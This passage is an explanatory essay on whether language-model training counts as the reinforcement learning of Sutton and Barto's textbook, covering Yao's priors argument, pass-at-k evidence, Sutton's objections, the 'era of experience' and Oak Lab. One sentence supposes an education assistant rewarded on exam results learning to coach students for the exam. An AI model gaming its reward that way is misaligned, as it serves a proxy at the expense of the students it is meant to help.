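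Improvements also spread more easily. A trucking company could not use New York's tax system, but one trained language model serves millions of users with different tasks. The companies that trained the models also sold them, so researchers did not have to persuade a manufacturer to try their methods.

### Did prior knowledge matter more than the algorithm?

Shunyu Yao, who began building agents from language models in 2019, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that reinforcement learning researchers had their priorities in the wrong order. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors (what the agent knows before it starts). For decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms and started nearly every experiment from scratch. He describes Sutton and Barto's textbook as "all about algorithms and almost nothing about environments or priors".

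OpenAI then concentrated on environments. It built Gym and tried to turn the web and the computer desktop into games for agents to practise on. Its agents became very good at the video game Dota but never came close to general computer use, and skills learned in one environment did not transfer to another. Yao thinks the missing part was prior knowledge, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 later supplied through pretraining.

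His own early work showed that this knowledge was not enough. In 2019 he trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The model needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not apply what it had learned to a new one. People do much better because they can think before they act. For example, a player may reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that she needs a weapon and that a locked chest might contain one.

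Yao's solution was to count thinking as an action. In classical theory this looks like a terrible idea, because thoughts change nothing in the outside world. They are like empty boxes added to a choice between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice between the two is worth $500,000 on average, but adding an endless number of empty boxes reduces that to nothing. A pretrained model, however, has been trained on so much human reasoning that it already tends to choose useful thoughts. Yao concludes that once a model has this knowledge and is allowed to reason, the reinforcement learning algorithm may be the most trivial part.

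The evidence on language models mostly supports Yao. A rule close to REINFORCE is good enough, while the choice of pretrained model decides whether training works at all. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning. But careless implementation lowered the performance ceiling by nine points in the same study, so the algorithm matters somewhat. His argument also overlaps with the one about computing power, since pretraining a model like GPT-3 takes an enormous amount of it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, so prior knowledge is not essential where practice is unlimited and the rules decide who wins.

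In the 1990s, Crites and Barto also built prior knowledge into their elevator dispatcher, but they had to do it by hand, for one building. Pretraining provides knowledge for thousands of tasks at once.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, reinforcement learning may only make a model better at using it. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 5% of the time. Over 64 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 96%. Raising its success rate to 80% through reinforcement learning would greatly improve its chance on the first attempt but barely change its chance over 64.

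Research from 2025 found that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it has many attempts. A model that concentrates on the methods that succeed most often may abandon a rare method that was the only way to solve a few problems. The source for this finding is an online discussion, *RL boosts sampling efficiency but reduces the reasoning capacity boundary*, which reports the research second-hand and so is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

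Other results from 2025 suggest the opposite. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 processor hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model found solution strategies that the original lacked and matched larger models on some tests. Researchers who use only short training runs may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can add.

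Guo and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power bring it out. They acknowledge that their pretraining data contained many worked solutions, some probably written by OpenAI's models. But they think reinforcement learning can discover ways of reasoning that human examples leave out. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes the scaling curves to how training selects between strategies, which is compatible with either view.

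The difference depends partly on how many attempts are counted. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the pretrained model can do each one but gets it right only 20% of the time. It would write the full solution about once in ten million attempts, which in practice means never. Training on easier problems that need only two or three of these steps can still raise its success rate on each step to 90%, and it would then solve the long problem in about 35% of attempts.

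The first attempt matters most for adoption, because chatbot users usually read only one answer and may be unable to pick the correct one out of 64. A company can therefore sell a model that is right 80% of the time but not one that is right 5% of the time, even if both contain the same knowledge.

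## Is today's reinforcement learning the kind the textbook described?

Language model training fits the 1998 textbook's definition of reinforcement learning. But the textbook's agents can keep learning for as long as they act, while language models mostly stop learning before anyone uses them. Sutton thinks this shows that the industry took the wrong approach. His critics think the approach already works but lacks continual learning.

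### When the learning stops

| | The textbook's agent | A language model during reinforcement learning | The same model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it learns | After every step | After batches of finished answers | Its weights stay fixed |
| Its experience | A stream that may never end | Separate episodes | Separate conversations or tasks |
| Where rewards come from | The environment | Automatic checks or a reward model | It usually gets none |
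| What it keeps | New values and a new policy | New weights | Text in its input and any saved notes |

Suppose the newcomer's tram is cancelled two days in a row. With a step size of 0.1, her estimate of the stop's value falls from −17.6 to −19.84 and then to −21.86. The five-minute walk brings the tram's value to −26.86, which is below the bicycle's −25, so she cycles on the third morning. A learner with a fixed policy would keep walking to the stop.

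A language model could also switch to recommending the bicycle if its input included a note about the two cancellations. Researchers call this in-context learning. But the model's weights would not change, and without the note it would recommend the tram again. Much of the dispute is about whether in-context learning is enough.

Some of the textbook's own applications did not learn continually either. The elevator dispatcher learned in a simulator before it was tested. Deep reinforcement learning had also moved away from step-by-step updates before language models became dominant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* notes that deep reinforcement learning systems almost always use batches and stored experience. Training in batches still counts as reinforcement learning, because Sutton and Barto defined the field by its problem rather than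 its techniques.

### Sutton's objections

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton said that reinforcement learning is about understanding your world, while large language models (LLMs) are about "mimicking people". LLMs can predict what a person would say, but in his view that is different from predicting what will happen.

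Sutton also said that large language models have no goal. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is better than another. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there has to be some truth to check it against.

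His other main complaint is that a language model doesn't learn from unexpected events. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights stay the same, whereas in temporal-difference learning, prediction errors drive every update.

Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. Sutton wants an agent to store such knowledge in its weights rather than in a limited window of text.

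Patel pointed out that language models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like planning. A program can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

This concession weakens the claim that language models have no goal. The claim fairly describes pretraining, but a model rewarded for correct proofs or working code does have a standard of success. The complaint about surprise is stronger because it applies to every model whose weights don't change during use.

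By June 2026 Sutton was aiming his criticism at "ordinary" generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said a language model alone can produce variations but can't tell which are good. He accepted that AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code are capable of "true discovery", because each has a way to evaluate its attempts.

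### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In the "era of simulation", programs mastered games and other closed problems with clear rewards. The "era of human data" brought language models, which can do far more kinds of task but depend on what people have already written. They expect an "era of experience", in which agents learn mainly from data they generate by acting.

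The agents Silver and Sutton propose would learn over months or years instead of in short exchanges. They would act directly on computers and equipment, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards would come from measured results. Today an expert might judge a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the assistant for changes in the user's sleep, activity and resting heart rate. They argue that an agent can't discover a better strategy if its judges fail to recognise that it is better.

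Measured results can mislead too. An education assistant rewarded for exam results could learn to coach students for the exam. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct the choice of measurements over time, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, using software that checks every step. But because it started with human proofs, AlphaProof is also good evidence for using imitation as a starting point.

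Silver and Sutton write that after programs such as AlphaZero, researchers "largely discarded" learning from experience. In their account, people's judgments replaced learned value functions in language models, and knowledge from human text reduced the need to explore. Reasoning in human terms also reduced the need for models of the world and for options, the multi-step actions introduced in 1999.

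Sutton made a similar complaint to reporters at China's World AI Conference in July 2026. Jin Yezi (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that Sutton was somewhat disappointed by the previous eight years. He said AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown the potential of learning from simulated experience, but the industry then neglected it and concentrated on human data. He saw the arrival of AI agents as a turning point.

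Silver and Sutton's essay also contains a good reason for the industry's choice. Reinforcement learning had not moved from simulators to open-ended problems, while language models could help with a huge range of tasks. A company that wanted a general product in 2020 had little reason to wait for an agent that could learn everything from experience.

### Oak Lab

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He said these methods needed fundamentally new ideas.

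According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab wants agents to learn in real time without storing or replaying data. In the long term, it aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Sutton told reporters that computers waste energy by moving data between memory and processors, and that a more brain-like design would leave the data in place.

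Sutton had presented a design for such an agent in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of it keeps learning, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent builds its own higher-level knowledge in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "on board a tram".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that achieves this.
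4. It learns a model of what the option leads to, including how long it takes and how often it fails.
5. It plans with that model.

Oak is supposed to find its own subgoals, whereas a person had to choose them in the 1999 work. Automating that choice would remove some of the expert work that made the industrial projects of the 1990s so expensive.

The main obstacle is that neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and may gradually get worse at learning anything. According to the blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's Oak talk, Sutton considered some parts of the design finished except for this problem, but had many ideas and no specific proposal for another part. Sutton now calls the forgetting of old skills "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

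Elsayed and colleagues trained deep networks without replay, which supports some of this optimism. But those networks had a tiny fraction of a trillion parameters, and each learned a single task. In July 2026, Oak Lab was still raising money and had not yet achieved its research goal.

### Why start with imitation?

Patel replied in October 2025 with *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, which compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but people could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He argues that imitation can similarly bring a model to the point where reinforcement learning works, even if later systems do without imitation.

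Patel's strongest evidence is that nobody knows how to train a model from scratch to solve olympiad problems or write whole applications, because such a model would produce almost no successes to reinforce. This argument is about as strong whether pretraining produces a model of the world or only a model of what people say.

Sutton replied in the interview that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He suspects that researchers become attached to human knowledge and lose to more scalable methods, as he had argued in *The Bitter Lesson*. AlphaGo Zero's victory over the versions trained on human games is a good example, though one of those versions had already beaten Lee Sedol. Patel accepts that a method without human data will probably win eventually, so he and Sutton disagree mostly about which kind of system will come first.

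Patel also calls imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. This claim is less convincing, because in pretraining the text supplies the right token whatever the model guesses.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, takes a middle position. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes, he said that developers are building "ghosts" that imitate people rather than systems that learn as animals do. He thinks developers can and should make them more animal-like over time.

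The critics have a strong case about goals and new solutions. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if its finished program passes every test. Opening a file or running a test brings no reward by itself, so training reinforces these steps because of the reward they can lead to. This is what the textbook means by maximizing return. Silver and Sutton themselves cite agents that run code and learn from the result as signs that the era of experience has begun.

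The Context (2026) used Sutton's June examples to argue against him. If Claude Code and AlphaProof can make discoveries, it argued, then so can a language model combined with an external judge and a memory. The language model is then a powerful source of variations within a system that makes discoveries, and hardly a dead end. This is a good answer to Sutton's broader claims about discovery, but it doesn't answer his complaint about learning, because finding a solution does not by itself make the agent better at its next task.

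Commercial success also supports the critics. In his July 2026 conference speech, Sutton himself said that current AI was very useful and had created real economic value, as Jin reported in *强化学习之父*. But he did not accept this as evidence of progress in understanding intelligence.

Patel concedes several of Sutton's other points: models need far more data than people do, depend on a limited supply of human text, and don't learn on the job. He also points out that a final reward provides little information. A right-or-wrong result gives at most one bit, although the attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, each result gives only about 0.08 bits on average.

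People learn from everything they observe. Sutton proposes that the agent learn a model of what follows each action, using all its observations and not just the reward. Patel says the simplest equivalent for a language model is to train it on everything it sees while working, but researchers have told him this doesn't work very well.

### Do any systems in use keep learning?

Simple reinforcement learning systems have learned while in use for years. Yahoo's news recommendation program learned continually from live clicks, and Facebook's Horizon platform did something similar in batches. But each system learned only a narrow task, and Yahoo's did not plan ahead.

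Developers usually give a language model new information by putting it into the input instead of updating the model. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model never changes. An assistant that saves notes about a client and reads them before each task would qualify.

Sutton has not been entirely consistent about where new knowledge should go. In the 2025 interview he wanted it to go into the weights, but he and Silver wrote in a footnote to their essay that a reinforcement learning algorithm may adapt by any means, including in context. By that definition, some current assistants already learn from experience while people use them. Notes work well for facts, such as how a client likes reports laid out, but it is less clear that they can replace practice at a difficult skill.

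There is little public evidence that widely used chatbots continuously update their weights from their own conversations. Companies are trying to build systems that learn in use. The episode list of Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* includes interviews about continual learning products at a company called Trajectory and with Silver about his company, Ineffable Intelligence. These interviews show that investors are interested, but they don't show that the products work.

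### What would count as the end of the delay?

If the delay ended when industry began routinely training products with reinforcement learning, it ended with language models. The Context's argument fits this view, because it requires only a system that can generate, judge and keep new solutions. Patel also thinks that current models receive a lot of real reinforcement learning.

He would still say that something important is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI laboratories pay for training environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that teaching models these skills in advance would be pointless if they could soon learn them on the job. If laboratories stopped buying such environments, that would therefore be one sign that continual learning had arrived.

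Sutton's standard is the strictest. He wants agents that learn the whole time they are in use, with no separate training phase, from rewards that depend on what happens to them. In July 2026 he predicted that in eight years the industry would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. If he is right, the delay for this part of the textbook will have lasted about 36 years, until 2034.

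A company could test how much the stricter standard matters. It could give two copies of an agent the same job for a month, let one update its weights and the other only keep notes, and then compare them on new cases. If the notes worked just as well, the company would have little reason to wait for Sutton's kind of agent.
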